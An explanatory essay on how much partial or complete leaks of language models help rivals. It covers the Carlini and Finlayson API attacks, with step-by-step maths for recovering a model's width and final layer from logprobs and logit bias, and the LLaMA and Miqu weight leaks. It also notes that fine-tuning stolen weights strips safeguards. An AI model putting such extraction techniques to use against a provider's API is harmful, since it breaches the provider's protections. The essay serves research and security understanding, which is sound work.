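# How much a partial leak of an AI model helps a rival

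## What model providers keep secret, and what is in dispute

A large language model is a program that predicts text. Companies such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic sell access to their models through an API, an interface that lets customers send text to a model and get text back. The model stays on the company's computers, and customers never receive its weights (also called parameters), the learned numbers that, together with the model's architecture, determine its output. The companies also tend not to disclose how large a model is or how they built it.

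In March 2024 two research groups showed that this arrangement leaked information. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) worked out the width of several OpenAI models from the probabilities that the API returned. For two older models, ada and babbage, they recovered the whole final layer for under $20. In *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024) found much the same weakness and estimated the width of OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo at about 4,096. Both results are partial disclosures, meaning the release, leak or inference of some but not all of what a provider keeps secret about a model.

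People disagree about how much a competitor gains from such a fragment. Some think it gains almost nothing, because the final layer is a small part of the model and does nothing by itself. Finlayson and colleagues write that knowing the model's width does not let a competitor fully recover the final layer or improve its own model, and Carlini and colleagues saw "no immediate practical consequences" of learning the layer.

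The opposing view, based on the same facts, is that a rival that learns a model's width has less left to guess, because width tends to go with total size, and size with cost. Carlini and colleagues also link width to total size, and add that the layer may reveal how a provider's models compare in size. OpenAI's conduct partly fits this view. It asked the group not to publish the width of the gpt-3.5-turbo models, while the paper gives the widths of three models that OpenAI had already retired. A company does not usually ask researchers to withhold a number it thinks is worthless, but the request may have been ordinary caution rather than a judgment about what competitors could do with the number.

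### From a prompt to a list of probabilities

The leak comes from the last step of the model's computation. First, the software splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. LLaMA, a family of models that Meta released in 2023, has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, and GPT-4 has one of about 100,000. The model then turns each token into a vector, a list of $h$ numbers, and passes the vectors through a series of stages called layers, each with its own weights. The number $h$ is called the model's width, or hidden dimension, and ranges from 4,096 in the smallest version of LLaMA to 8,192 in the largest.

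At the end of the stack the model has a single vector for the prompt $x$, written $g(x)$, from which it will predict the next token. The final layer turns this vector into scores. It consists of a table of weights $W$, the projection matrix, with one row for each token in the vocabulary and $h$ columns:

$$z = W\,g(x)$$

Each entry $z_i$ is a logit, the raw score of token $i$. The softmax function converts the logits into probabilities that add up to 1:

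$$P_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

The logarithm of $P_i$ is the token's log-probability, or logprob. The software picks the next token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the computation.

In a toy example, the vocabulary has three tokens, the width is two, and the matrix $W$ has the rows (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, −1). If the hidden vector for some prompt is (1, 2), the logits are 1, 2 and −1. The probabilities are then about 26, 70.5 and 3.5 percent, and the logprobs are about −1.35, −0.35 and −3.35. Every logprob is its logit minus the same constant (here about 2.35), so the gaps between logprobs equal the gaps between logits. The third logit is the first minus the second for every prompt, because all three logits are computed from only two numbers. Real models have the same kind of dependence among tens of thousands of logits computed from a few thousand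 numbers, and both groups used it to find the width.

An API could return the full list of logits for every prompt, but Carlini and colleagues knew of no commercial service that did. Finlayson and colleagues think this is probably because full lists are large and expensive to send, and perhaps also because they are good material for distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. In early 2024, OpenAI's API returned the logprobs of the five most likely tokens. It also had a setting called logit bias, which let customers raise or lower the scores of up to 300 chosen tokens by as much as 100. In the toy case, a bias of +3 on the third token raises its probability from 3.5 to 42 percent. Developers use the setting to block unwanted words, among other things. OpenAI and Google restricted their APIs after Carlini and colleagues reported the attack.

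*What do your logits know?* (2026) found that a model's 20 highest output scores, or logits, were enough to predict, better than chance, attributes of an input that the query had not asked about. This leak reveals some of the information the model extracted from a particular input, but it tells a competitor little about how the model is built.

### What providers hide, and why

The weights are the obvious secret, since anyone who has all of them and knows the architecture can run the model. The projection matrix is a small share of them. In the smallest LLaMA, it has 32,000 × 4,096 entries, or about 131 million of the roughly 7 billion weights (around 2 percent).

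A model's architecture and size are a separate secret from its weights, and a much smaller one, because the number of layers, the width and a few similar choices fit on a page. "Size" usually means the total number of weights, but the term has become ambiguous. A mixture-of-experts model uses only some of its weights for each token, so its total size is larger than its active size, the number of weights used per token. The active size has more to do with how much computation each answer takes.

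Providers can also hide their training data and training methods, from the order in which they present the data to the way they adjust the model afterwards with human feedback. With newer models, they can also hide the reasoning text that the model generates before an answer. Willison (2026) notes in *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google send this text to customers only in encrypted form. Providers can keep their running costs secret too. Outsiders see the price of a query, but they can't work out its cost from the price unless they know the provider's margin, which may be negative.

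*Untangling AI Openness* (Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma, 2026) gives a longer list of components, which includes computing hardware, source code, system prompts (standing instructions that the provider puts before the customer's text), operating records and the people who do the work. It argues that each component can be open or closed to a different degree, and that policymakers are mistaken when they call a whole system open or closed. An experienced engineer's knowledge is partly tacit, meaning that it comes from practice and documents do not fully convey it, so a leak of documents would not give a rival all of it.

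OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) cites "the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models" as the reasons for withholding the model's architecture, size, hardware, training compute, dataset construction and training method. OpenAI said it planned to share further details with outside parties who could advise it on how to weigh those two concerns against the scientific value of openness. In Carlini and colleagues' summary of the reasons, these models are expensive to train, and a model is easier to attack when more is known about it. Because the first reason concerns competitors and the second concerns attackers, a fragment of a model could be worthless to a competing firm and still be of some use to an attacker, or the other way round.

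OpenAI was selective about what it kept secret even in 2023. It published a curve showing how its models' prediction error fell as training compute rose, but scaled the compute axis so that GPT-4 sits at 1. Readers could see the shape of the trend but not how much compute the company had used.

Three and a half years later, much of this still holds. On September 3, 2026, OpenAI published the *GPT-6 Astra System Card*, a document describing the model's abilities and safety tests. A third-party catalogue entry, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives the model's price as $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, and lists its parameter count and architecture as undisclosed. A catalogue is weak evidence that a figure appears nowhere, but it indicates what an interested outsider could find. In the system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic calls the training data a "proprietary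 mix" of public web material, public and private datasets and synthetic data. The card also states that the two products share the same underlying weights, a partial and voluntary disclosure.

Providers now disclose somewhat more about their training data, because European Union law requires a public summary of it. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) covers the types and quantities of data, and Anthropic published its *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 in July. For GPT-4, OpenAI had said little more than that it used public data and data licensed from third parties.

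### Who receives the leak

How much a leak helps a rival depends largely on who the rival is. A competing laboratory with its own computing power can already train large models, but it doesn't know which design choices worked for the leader or what they cost. It can also buy access like any other customer and distill the model. According to The Decoder's *Google and OpenAI complain about distillation attacks that clone their AI models*, Google described one campaign that sent over 100,000 requests to its Gemini model in an attempt to clone it, and OpenAI told the US Congress that the Chinese company DeepSeek had used disguised methods to copy American models. These accusations come from interested parties, but they suggest that a leaked fragment should be judged by what it gives such a laboratory beyond ordinary customer access. Carlini and colleagues left open whether attacks like theirs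 threaten developers any more than distillation already does.

A state's goals are harder to identify. It may want a working copy for its own agencies or a shortcut for its domestic laboratories. It may also only want to estimate how far ahead a foreign developer is, and a few accurate figures could be enough for that. Nobel and colleagues warn that adversaries can use openness to save years of work and billions of dollars, and they give DeepSeek as an example. But they are discussing open AI components in general, which can include complete sets of weights, so their warning gives little support for the same claim about a single layer.

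A thief who only wants to run the model, either to avoid paying for it or to get rid of the provider's safeguards, needs all or nearly all of the weights. With only 2 percent of them, the thief has no working chatbot, not even a weak one.

A partial leak could harm the provider without helping a competitor build a better model, because the leaked pieces may help someone prepare further attacks. Carlini and colleagues note that the stolen layer makes the model slightly less of a black box, which might help with later attacks, but they did not test this. Finlayson and colleagues describe more specific uses. With the information their method recovers, a customer can look for tokens that the model can never rank first and use them to provoke unexpected behavior. Their method also makes it cheaper to obtain full outputs, which other researchers had already used to reconstruct hidden prompts.

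### Direct use and strategic information

Disclosed material can help a rival in two ways. Direct use means running, copying or improving a model with the material. Strategic information is a fact that changes what a rival believes or decides, whether or not the material can be run. A complete file of weights offers both. Anyone can already build a model with a width of 4,096, as Meta did with the smallest LLaMA, so learning that number is of no direct use and could help a competitor only as strategic information.

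The usefulness of a leak for direct use depends heavily on how complete it is, but its strategic usefulness does not, because a single number can settle how a rival should spend a large budget. Strategic usefulness is usually measured by the value of information, which is how much better a rival's best decision becomes, on average, once it knows the fact. If the rival would have made the same decision anyway, the value is zero, however closely the provider guarded the fact.

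A rival also has to interpret the leaked information correctly, and past attempts have had mixed results. Finlayson and colleagues inferred from gpt-3.5-turbo's width of 4,096 that it probably had around 7 billion active parameters, because most known transformers of that width are about that size. They warned that the total could be much higher if the model was a mixture of experts. A year earlier, *Fundamentals of Generative Large Language Models and Perspectives in Cyber-Defense* (2023) used OpenAI's published curve of prediction error against training compute to estimate GPT-4's size, and got around 17 trillion parameters. A model that large would have needed some 28 trillion tokens of training text, about 60 times what was available when OpenAI trained the earlier GPT-3, and the paper guessed that GPT-4 worked more like a mixture of experts instead.

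The two positions of 2024 partly address different questions. When Finlayson and colleagues say that knowing a model's width will not let a competitor recover the final layer or improve its own model, they are mostly denying that the width is directly useful. The other side is concerned with what a rival can infer from the width, such as Finlayson and colleagues' own estimate of 7 billion active parameters. But that side has to show more than a correlation between width and size. It has to identify a rival that did not already know the model's size, and a decision that the rival would have made differently if it had known.

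## What a complete copy of the weights gives a rival

Running a stolen model is easiest for a rival that has every weight. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the US policy research organization RAND, concluded that a thief with the whole file would need only the model's architecture, which the thief may be able to infer from the structure of the weights, and computing power for inference, the work of generating answers. RAND put the cost of inference at less than half a cent per thousand tokens and cited a reported $78 million for training GPT-4. At those prices, the money spent on training would buy more than 15 trillion tokens of output.

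### What the holder can do, and what is still missing

The holder can also change the model by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on a smaller set of new data. NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), a report from a US Commerce Department agency, covers weights that developers publish on purpose, but stolen weights work the same way. Fine-tuning takes much less skill and computing power than training from scratch, and it can remove the safeguards the developer built in. The developer can't take the weights back or see what people do with them. Customers of a closed model can sometimes get around its safeguards with clever prompts, but the provider can watch for this because the model runs on its computers.

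A complete copy also removes the limits of the API. Someone with the weights can compute the logit of every token, rather than a handful of logprobs, and the vectors inside each layer, for as many prompts as their hardware can run. They can therefore distill the model as much as they like without a provider closing their account. They can also study how the model was designed. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a later RAND report (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), notes that access to weights can reveal some of the innovations that went into making them.

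A complete copy of the weights does not reveal everything about how the model was made. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) points out that users of an open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download) cannot reproduce it from scratch without the training code and data. The weights are the result of training and contain no record of the data mixture, the failed experiments or the reasons for the choices that worked. A thief who wants to build the next model has to get that knowledge elsewhere or develop it independently.

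Some thieves would also lack the hardware to run the model. Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model from 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to Clark in *Import AI 465*. At two bytes per parameter, the file would be 5.6 terabytes, far more than a home computer can hold in memory. A laboratory or a state can assemble enough machines to run such a model, though serving it to millions of customers would take many more.

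### The LLaMA leak

In February 2023, Meta released LLaMA to researchers it approved case by case. CyberScoop reported that in early March someone posted a download link on the message board 4chan, and that copies spread quickly through file-sharing networks. Vice's *Facebook’s Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online* describes this as the first public leak of a major technology company's proprietary model. Meta sent copyright takedown requests, but by then it could not recover the copies.

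The first people to use the leaked files in public were hobbyists. gHacks' *Brace for impact* reproduces a March 4 post by David Rose, who had loaded the smallest LLaMA in about 22 gigabytes of graphics memory and was trying out prompts. Researchers at Stanford also fine-tuned LLaMA to follow instructions, producing a model called Alpaca. *Runaway LLaMA*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, contrasts these researchers with people who would use the leaked copy, and the Stanford team held back Alpaca's weights while it discussed the matter with Meta. Alpaca is therefore good evidence of what a university group can do with a full set of weights, but not of what the leak changed.

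No competitor visibly gained ground from the LLaMA leak. OpenAI released GPT-4 in the same month, and it led the Epoch Capabilities Index, the research organization Epoch AI's composite of many benchmark scores, for about a year, so OpenAI had no need of LLaMA. Meta had few customers to lose because it was not selling LLaMA as a product. The leak probably mattered most to people who had no capable model of their own.

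### The Miqu leak

The next leak involved Mistral, a French developer that did sell access to its models. Around January 28, 2024, a user called "Miqu Dev" posted a model with 70 billion weights on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. VentureBeat reported that Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, soon confirmed that an employee of a customer with early access had leaked an old Mistral model, which was watermarked and quantized.

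A quantized copy stores each weight in fewer bits. At 16 bits per weight, 70 billion weights take up 140 gigabytes, and at 4 bits they take up 35. Since 4 bits allow only 16 different values, the software has to round each weight to one of them. If the values are 0.1 apart, a weight of 0.237 becomes 0.2. Another user soon posted an "unquantized" version of Miqu, but converting the numbers back to a longer format cannot restore the digits lost in rounding.

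The rounded copy still performed well. The Decoder's *Unintentional AI leak from Mistral becomes an unexpected powerhouse* reports that in early community tests it mostly matched or beat Mixtral, Mistral's best open model at the time, and in a few it beat the company's Mistral Medium. The tests were informal, and outsiders had no full-precision original to compare the copy with, so the results don't show exactly how much the rounding reduced the model's ability. But it can't have destroyed most of that ability if the copy could match Mistral's newer products.

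The earlier three-token toy model helps explain why. Suppose rounding in the earlier layers shifts its hidden vector from (1, 2) to (1.1, 1.9). The probabilities move from about 26, 70.5 and 3.5 percent to about 30, 66 and 4 percent, and the second token is still the most likely. Someone with a perfect copy of only the final layer has no hidden vector to put into it, so they can't compute any probabilities. The number of stolen bytes is therefore a poor guide to what a thief can run. A 4-bit copy of a whole 16-bit model works with a quarter of the original's bytes, but a quarter of the layers at full precision would not produce usable text.

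Hobbyists were again the visible users. *Senku 70B Full GGUF*, a page on Hugging Face, offers a fine-tuned model built on the unquantized version of the leak and reports its score on one benchmark. Mistral did not demand that Hugging Face remove Miqu, and Mensch only commented that the poster "might consider attribution." Mistral had little to lose, because it had finished the model's main training on the day it released Mistral 7B, in September 2023, and the file was about four months old when it leaked. By then Mistral was giving away Mixtral, which was nearly as good.

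No rival laboratory has announced that it used Miqu, but any that did would have had good reason to keep quiet, especially since the file contained a watermark. The next model to overtake GPT-4 on Epoch's index was Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus.

Miqu's own history is better evidence that a full set of weights can help a competing company. Mensch said Mistral made the model by retraining Llama 2, Meta's next family of models, so it could quickly start working with a few selected customers. Meta had published those weights, so there was no theft, but a thief could use stolen weights in the same way. Mistral still needed a computing cluster and people who knew how to train a model, but the weights gave it a better starting point and saved it time.

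### Why RAND singled out the weights

RAND counted one of these leaks, and arguably both, as the irreversible loss of one of the most capable models of its time. Its 2024 report drew on interviews with 32 experts, including staff at leading AI companies, and gave two reasons for focusing on weights. The first is that weights combine everything expensive about a model. A rival that steals them avoids paying for the computing power and data needed to reproduce them, and doesn't have to work out the training methods.

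The second reason is that weights are easier to guard than other secrets. The file is large, so a defender is more likely to notice or stop a copy, and most employees who use the model never need to read the whole file. An engineer can memorize the architecture, and many more people need to know it. Training data often comes from public sources or commercial sellers, so the developer has less control over it. For this reason, a developer might sensibly protect the weights first even if its methods were just as valuable to a rival, so RAND's choice is only moderate evidence that weights matter most.

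RAND recommended that developers keep the weights on a few monitored systems, give fewer people access to them, and work toward physical limits on how fast data can leave those systems. At one megabyte per second, a 5.6-terabyte file would take about 65 days to copy. Miqu suggests a weakness in this defense, because a thief who can quantize the file to 4 bits before sending it, or who finds a version the provider has already quantized, could copy it in about 16 days. RAND did not think anyone could yet protect an internet-connected model against the most capable states, and estimated that the necessary measures might take five years to develop and put in place.

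In their 2026 RAND report, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say that a developer that wants to protect its methods should first secure its weights to a suitable level and then add further measures. They think most leading developers may already be taking many of the measures at the lower levels. At the higher levels, where the attacker is a capable state, they expect some developers to need government help.

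In 2024, the concern was mostly about later models. Sella Nevo, who led RAND's work on weights, told VentureBeat that models could plausibly have significant national security importance within two years. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) provides some support for this. In April 2026, Anthropic announced that its Claude Mythos Preview could find software vulnerabilities by itself, and that partner organizations were already using it to find and fix flaws before its public release. In June, 21 notable organizations disclosed around 1,500 serious vulnerabilities, more than 3.5 times the monthly record before the model's release. Epoch thinks AI was probably responsible, although timing alone does not prove it. Someone who had stolen the model in April could have looked for the same flaws while many were still unpatched.

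### How long a stolen copy stays valuable

The advantage a rival gets from stolen weights shrinks as other models improve. One way to estimate how fast is to measure how long the best model keeps its lead. GPT-4 led Epoch's index for a year, the longest lead so far. The second longest, by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* adds that the lead changed hands 17 times after Claude 3 Opus took it in early 2024, and that the median stay at the top was about seven weeks.

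These changes each put a new model in the lead, but not necessarily a new company. For example, OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro seven weeks after GPT-5.4 Pro, and it scores more than three points higher on the index. A rival that had stolen GPT-5.4 Pro would have fallen behind OpenAI again in that time, even though its copy still worked just as well.

Another way is to measure how long it takes before people can download an equally good model for free. The NTIA recommended in 2024 that the US government track this delay, and Epoch AI measured it for January 1 to May 28, 2026. For each day, its researchers took the best open-weight model available and found the most recent date on which the leading model was not significantly better. They tested significance by repeatedly resampling the benchmark scores. The average delay was four months, or six if the open model's estimated score had to be higher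 than the leading model's. Epoch's earlier estimate, for January 2023 to October 2025, was three months.

The delay varies with the task. In July 2026, Clark reported a finding by the AI Security Institute, a UK government body, that recent open models performed as well on narrow cybersecurity tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the delay had been six to ten months. It was longer on simulated attacks that required many steps. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a delay of about seven months on a test of reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly.

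For a rival that only wants to use a model, these figures suggest that a theft saves at most roughly the time the rival would have needed to build an equal model itself or the time until somebody publishes one, whichever is shorter. A laboratory two months behind the leader saves about two months. A laboratory two years behind saves months rather than years, because it could otherwise have waited for an open model. If the stolen model is already four months old, as Miqu was, the theft may save almost no time.

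This limit could be too low. Epoch warns that open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks than on public ones, perhaps because their developers optimize more for the public tests. Clark, who co-founded Anthropic and so is not a neutral judge of its competitors, also thinks that some open models generalize less well than their scores suggest. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) claim in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that nobody used DeepSeek's R1 for economically valuable work, despite the attention it received in January 2025. By August 2026 they considered Kimi K3 and another open model, GLM 5.3, capable of many of the coding tasks that customers pay for. A stolen closed model could therefore have been commercially useful for longer than benchmark comparisons imply.

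Epoch's figures also cover only models that outsiders have been able to test. Leading companies sometimes hold back their strongest models, and a thief who took one of those would have a longer head start. If an attacker uses a stolen model to break into a network in the first week, the release of an equal open model four months later doesn't undo the damage. A rival that keeps training the stolen model, as Mistral did with the openly released Llama 2, may also carry part of the advantage into its next product.

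### Whether methods are worth more than weights

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues make perhaps the best case that a laboratory's methods are worth more to a rival than any file of weights. They accept that a stolen file gives the thief "immediate, deployable capability," but only that of one model. A better training method can improve every model the thief builds afterwards. Their example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers adjust a model according to people's judgments of its answers. A rival that had learned this technique before its publication would have had no new model to deploy immediately, but it could have made each of its later language models much more usable.

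The same report cites an estimate that, between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance in language models about every eight months, which is close to a threefold gain per year. If a rival with $100 million to spend on computing got a year's worth of these gains early, it could train as though it had about $300 million. Few thefts would yield that much, because the estimate covers progress across the whole field, much of it public.

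The best reply is that a better method makes a rival's existing resources more productive, so it doesn't help a rival that has no computing cluster. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues largely concede this. They write that a stolen training recipe is useful only to someone with enough computing power, data and engineering talent, although a thief without these could sell it to someone who has them. They also cite DeepSeek as a company that partly made up for limited hardware with better methods, but even DeepSeek already had a great deal of equipment. It reported spending $5.6 million on computing for the final training run of its V3 model, while outside analysts have put its total spending on servers at around $1.6 billion.

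Methods also lose their value as others discover them. The RAND report predicts that some will give an advantage for only weeks and others for years, but it does not measure what any particular theft would be worth. The four-month delay in Epoch's data suggests that open developers often find the same methods as the leaders, or others that work about as well, within months. That delay is an average, so a few important techniques could stay secret for much longer.

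Whether a model's weights or the methods behind it are worth more probably depends on the rival. A criminal group or a small company that can't train a large model gains a great deal from the weights but little from a method. A leading laboratory already has its own model, which may be only weeks or months behind, and if it sold a copy of someone else's, a watermark or a familiar pattern of answers could reveal the theft. It could use a stolen method in its next model with much less risk of discovery. The method is therefore likely to be worth more to such a laboratory, and it may also be much easier to leak. Participants in a RAND workshop said that even an idea as important as the attention mechanism, which lets a model relate the words in a text to one another, could leak through an overheard phone call.

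## How one layer was recovered through an API

In the 2024 leak, two groups of researchers sent prompts to OpenAI's API, much as a paying customer would, and applied linear algebra to the probabilities it returned. This worked because a model's logits can't vary independently.

### Counting the directions in the output

The simplest example has a vocabulary of three tokens and a width of one, so the hidden vector is a single number. Finlayson and colleagues also use this shape to illustrate the leak. Suppose the entries of the final layer $W$ are 1, 0 and −1. A prompt whose hidden number is 1 then has logits of 1, 0 and −1, and a prompt whose hidden number is 2 has logits of 2, 0 and −2. The customer sees only the logprobs, which are about −0.41, −1.41 and −2.41 for the first prompt and −0.14, −2.14 and −4.14 for the second. Subtracting each list's average recovers the logits (1, 0, −1) and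 (2, 0, −2).

The second list is exactly twice the first. Every other prompt would also give a multiple of (1, 0, −1), so all the outputs lie on one straight line in three-dimensional space. A customer can conclude that the width is one, because with a width of two the second list would almost certainly point in another direction. But with only three tokens, the customer couldn't tell a width of two from a width of three, because lists of three numbers that average zero have only two independent directions. The method therefore needs a vocabulary larger than the width, which real models easily have.

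Nobody can check thousands of directions by eye, so both groups used a standard calculation, the singular value decomposition. It takes a matrix $Q$ whose columns are the collected outputs and finds how far they extend along each of a set of perpendicular directions. These extents are the singular values, and a value of zero means that no output extends in that direction. In the toy case:

$$Q=\begin{pmatrix}1&2\\0&0\\-1&-2\end{pmatrix},\qquad Q^\top Q=\begin{pmatrix}2&4\\4&8\end{pmatrix}$$

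The singular values are the square roots of the eigenvalues of $Q^\top Q$. Those eigenvalues add up to 10 (the sum of the diagonal) and multiply to 2 × 8 − 4 × 4 = 0, so they are 10 and 0. The singular values are therefore about 3.16 and 0. Only one is nonzero, so the width is one.

Computers round their results, so the zeros are never exact in practice. If the second output came back as (2, 0.01, −2.01), the singular values would be about 3.17 and 0.005, and the first would be nearly 600 times the second. Carlini and colleagues look for the largest ratio between neighboring singular values and take its position in the list as the width.

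The general argument takes only a few lines. For $n$ prompts and a vocabulary of $l$ tokens, the matrix of logits is

$$Q = W H$$

where $W$ has $l$ rows and $h$ columns, and $H$ has $h$ rows and one column for each prompt's hidden vector. The rank of a matrix is its number of independent directions, and the rank of a product can't exceed that of either factor. The rank of $Q$ is therefore at most $h$. It equals $h$ if the columns of $W$ are independent and the prompts are varied enough for their hidden vectors to use all $h$ directions.

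The customer also needs more than $h$ outputs, since $n$ outputs can span at most $n$ directions. Carlini and colleagues demonstrated this on Pythia-1.4B, an open model with a width of 2,048. With 1,024 or 1,536 outputs, every singular value was substantial, so they couldn't determine the width. Once they had slightly more than 2,048 outputs, the number of substantial values stopped growing.

### Recovering the layer up to an unknown matrix

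The same decomposition yields most of the final layer. It splits $Q$ into three factors, $Q = U\Sigma V^\top$, where $U$ holds the directions, $\Sigma$ the singular values, and $V$ the position of each prompt along those directions. Carlini and colleagues show that

$$U\Sigma = W G$$

for some unknown matrix $G$ with $h$ rows and $h$ columns. In the toy case, $U\Sigma$ is about (2.24, 0, −2.24), which is the true layer (1, 0, −1) multiplied by 2.24. The customer sees the first list but not the multiplier. A layer of (2.24, 0, −2.24) with hidden numbers of about 0.45 and 0.89 would produce exactly the same outputs as the real model.

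A wide model has the same ambiguity. For any invertible matrix $S$, replacing $W$ with $WS$ and every hidden vector $g$ with $S^{-1}g$ leaves the logits unchanged, because $WS \cdot S^{-1}g = Wg$. Carlini and colleagues prove that the earlier layers of a transformer, the architecture of nearly all large language models, can be changed to produce $S^{-1}g$ instead of $g$, so the outputs alone cannot determine $W$ exactly. For the smallest LLaMA, $G$ would have about 17 million unknown entries, compared with 131 million in $W$.

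Most models have a normalization step that narrows this ambiguity. Just before the final layer, it rescales the hidden vector to a fixed length, which puts all the hidden vectors on a sphere. $W$ turns this sphere into an ellipsoid, whose shape determines $W$ up to a rotation. This eliminates about half of the unknown numbers in $G$. Khilar (2026), in *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing*, carried out this reconstruction on a toy model of width 64 and matched the true layer almost to the limit of the computer's precision.

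Finding the ellipsoid would be much harder for a commercial model. Each output gives one equation for the ellipsoid, which has $h(h+1)/2$ unknowns for a model of width $h$. That is 2,080 unknowns for a width of 64 but about 8.4 million for a width of 4,096. Carlini and colleagues had an efficient algorithm only for the version of the attack that leaves all of $G$ unknown.

Extra knowledge could remove the ambiguity. A customer who knew the hidden vectors could solve for $W$ directly, and Carlini and colleagues cite a 2021 attack on a similar case, a private final layer on top of a published model. They also point out that providers often quantize their weights to 4 or 8 bits. Very few choices of $G$, perhaps only the right one, would give every entry of the layer a permitted value. But no efficient general method is known for the kind of problem that finding the right $G$ poses.

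### Why the method stops there

A customer who has recovered $W$ up to $G$ also has the hidden vectors, up to the matching change. Treating these vectors as the outputs of the layer below and repeating the procedure fails because the layers below contain nonlinear functions, which do more than multiply by constants and add. Suppose one of them turns a single number $x$ into the pair $(x, x^2)$. The inputs 1, 2 and 3 give (1, 1), (2, 4) and (3, 9), which do not lie on a line. The decomposition would count two directions although only one number varies, and it would not reveal the squaring.

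Noise makes the problem worse. In the podcast interview *Cryptanalyzing LLMs with Nicholas Carlini* (Security Cryptography Whatever, 2025), Carlini said that companies often run models at about 8 bits of precision, which adds error to every sum. An attacker can average out this error over many outputs with a single linear layer, but not once the error has passed through a nonlinear function with unknown weights.

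Researchers have extracted whole networks of up to about eight layers, but with a different method and under much easier conditions. Carlini explained in the interview that those networks used an activation function called ReLU, which outputs zero for a negative input and the input itself otherwise. Each neuron (a unit that computes one number within a layer) therefore switches on at a sharp threshold. An attacker can work out the weights that feed the neuron by comparing how steeply the network's output changes just below and just above that threshold.

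To find the threshold, the attacker has to send in arbitrary numbers at high precision, but a language model accepts only tokens. Most recent language models also use smooth activation functions, which have no sharp threshold. Carlini and colleagues note in their 2024 paper that these attacks can't handle attention or normalization either.

### From five logprobs to a full list of logits

The derivation so far assumes a full list of logits, while OpenAI's API returned only the five highest logprobs. Both groups used logit bias to get the rest. Suppose a customer adds a large bias $B$ to token $i$, which pushes it into the top five, and leaves the model's favorite token, $R$, alone. The API then returns

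$$y_i = z_i + B - C, \qquad y_R = z_R - C$$

where $C$ is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. The customer doesn't know $C$, but it is the same in both equations, so subtracting one from the other removes it:

$$z_i - z_R = y_i - y_R - B$$

The customer knows everything on the right. (The formula printed by Carlini and colleagues has the opposite sign on $B$, apparently a misprint. Finlayson and colleagues have an equivalent of the one above.)

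As an example, suppose the API for the earlier toy model of width two, which gave one prompt the logits 1, 2 and −1, returns only the top two logprobs. Without a bias, the customer sees −0.35 for the second token and −1.35 for the first, but nothing for the third. The first logit is therefore 1 below the second. When the customer adds a bias of +4 to the third token, the API returns −0.41 for that token and −1.41 for the second. Subtracting the second logprob from the third and then removing the bias gives −0.41 + 1.41 − 4 = −3, so the third logit is 3 below the second. If the customer sets the second logit to zero, the full list is (−1, 0, −3), which is the true list shifted down by 2. The shift doesn't matter, because softmax gives the same probabilities when every logit moves by the same amount.

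With five logprobs per query, one is used for the reference token and the other four reveal new logits, so a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens takes 25,000 queries per prompt. Finding the width takes fewer queries per prompt, because the customer needs the logits of only slightly more than $h$ tokens. For a width of 2,048, that is about 500 queries for each of about 2,050 prompts, or roughly a million in total.

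Carlini and colleagues also found a way to get several outputs from one request. They gave one token such a large bias that the model kept repeating it, and gave four others a slightly smaller bias. The API returned logprobs at every step, and each step served as a new prompt because the text had grown by one token.

The API that Finlayson and colleagues queried gave slightly different answers to the same query, perhaps because OpenAI ran copies of the model on different hardware. They identified which copy had answered by leaving two tokens unbiased and measuring the gap between those tokens' logprobs, so each query revealed only three new values.

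They also found that once a customer has $h$ independent outputs, about $h$ values of the output for a later prompt determine the rest, just as two logits determine the third in the toy model of width two. For a model like gpt-3.5-turbo, they estimated that this cuts the number of queries per output from 25,000 to about 800.

### What the two groups measured

Carlini and colleagues first tried the method on six open models whose widths they could check. The estimate was correct or one too low for five of them, including LLaMA models with widths of 4,096 and 8,192. For GPT-2 Small, an OpenAI model from 2019, the estimate was 757 instead of 768. The researchers looked inside the model and found that its hidden vectors used only 757 directions at its normal precision. At higher precision they could detect all 768, but about a dozen were extremely faint. The method therefore counts the directions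 a model noticeably uses, which can be slightly fewer than its width.

The group also recovered the final layers of these six models. To measure the error, they used the true layer to find the best $G$, which an attacker could not do. The typical error per weight was between 0.00003 and 0.0006, compared with 0.02 for a randomly initialized model.

They then attacked five OpenAI models, with the company's permission. Carlini and colleagues report the following widths and costs:

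| OpenAI model | Width | Cost of finding the width | Cost of the final layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI confirmed that all five widths were exactly right. Carlini and colleagues write that their layer-stealing attack also worked for all five models, but they extracted the layer only from ada and babbage. They did not extract it from the other three, to protect the weights, and estimated the cost instead. The typical errors for ada and babbage were 0.0005 and 0.0007, again after choosing the best $G$. Carlini said in a podcast interview that he sent the stolen weights to OpenAI and the company said they were correct.

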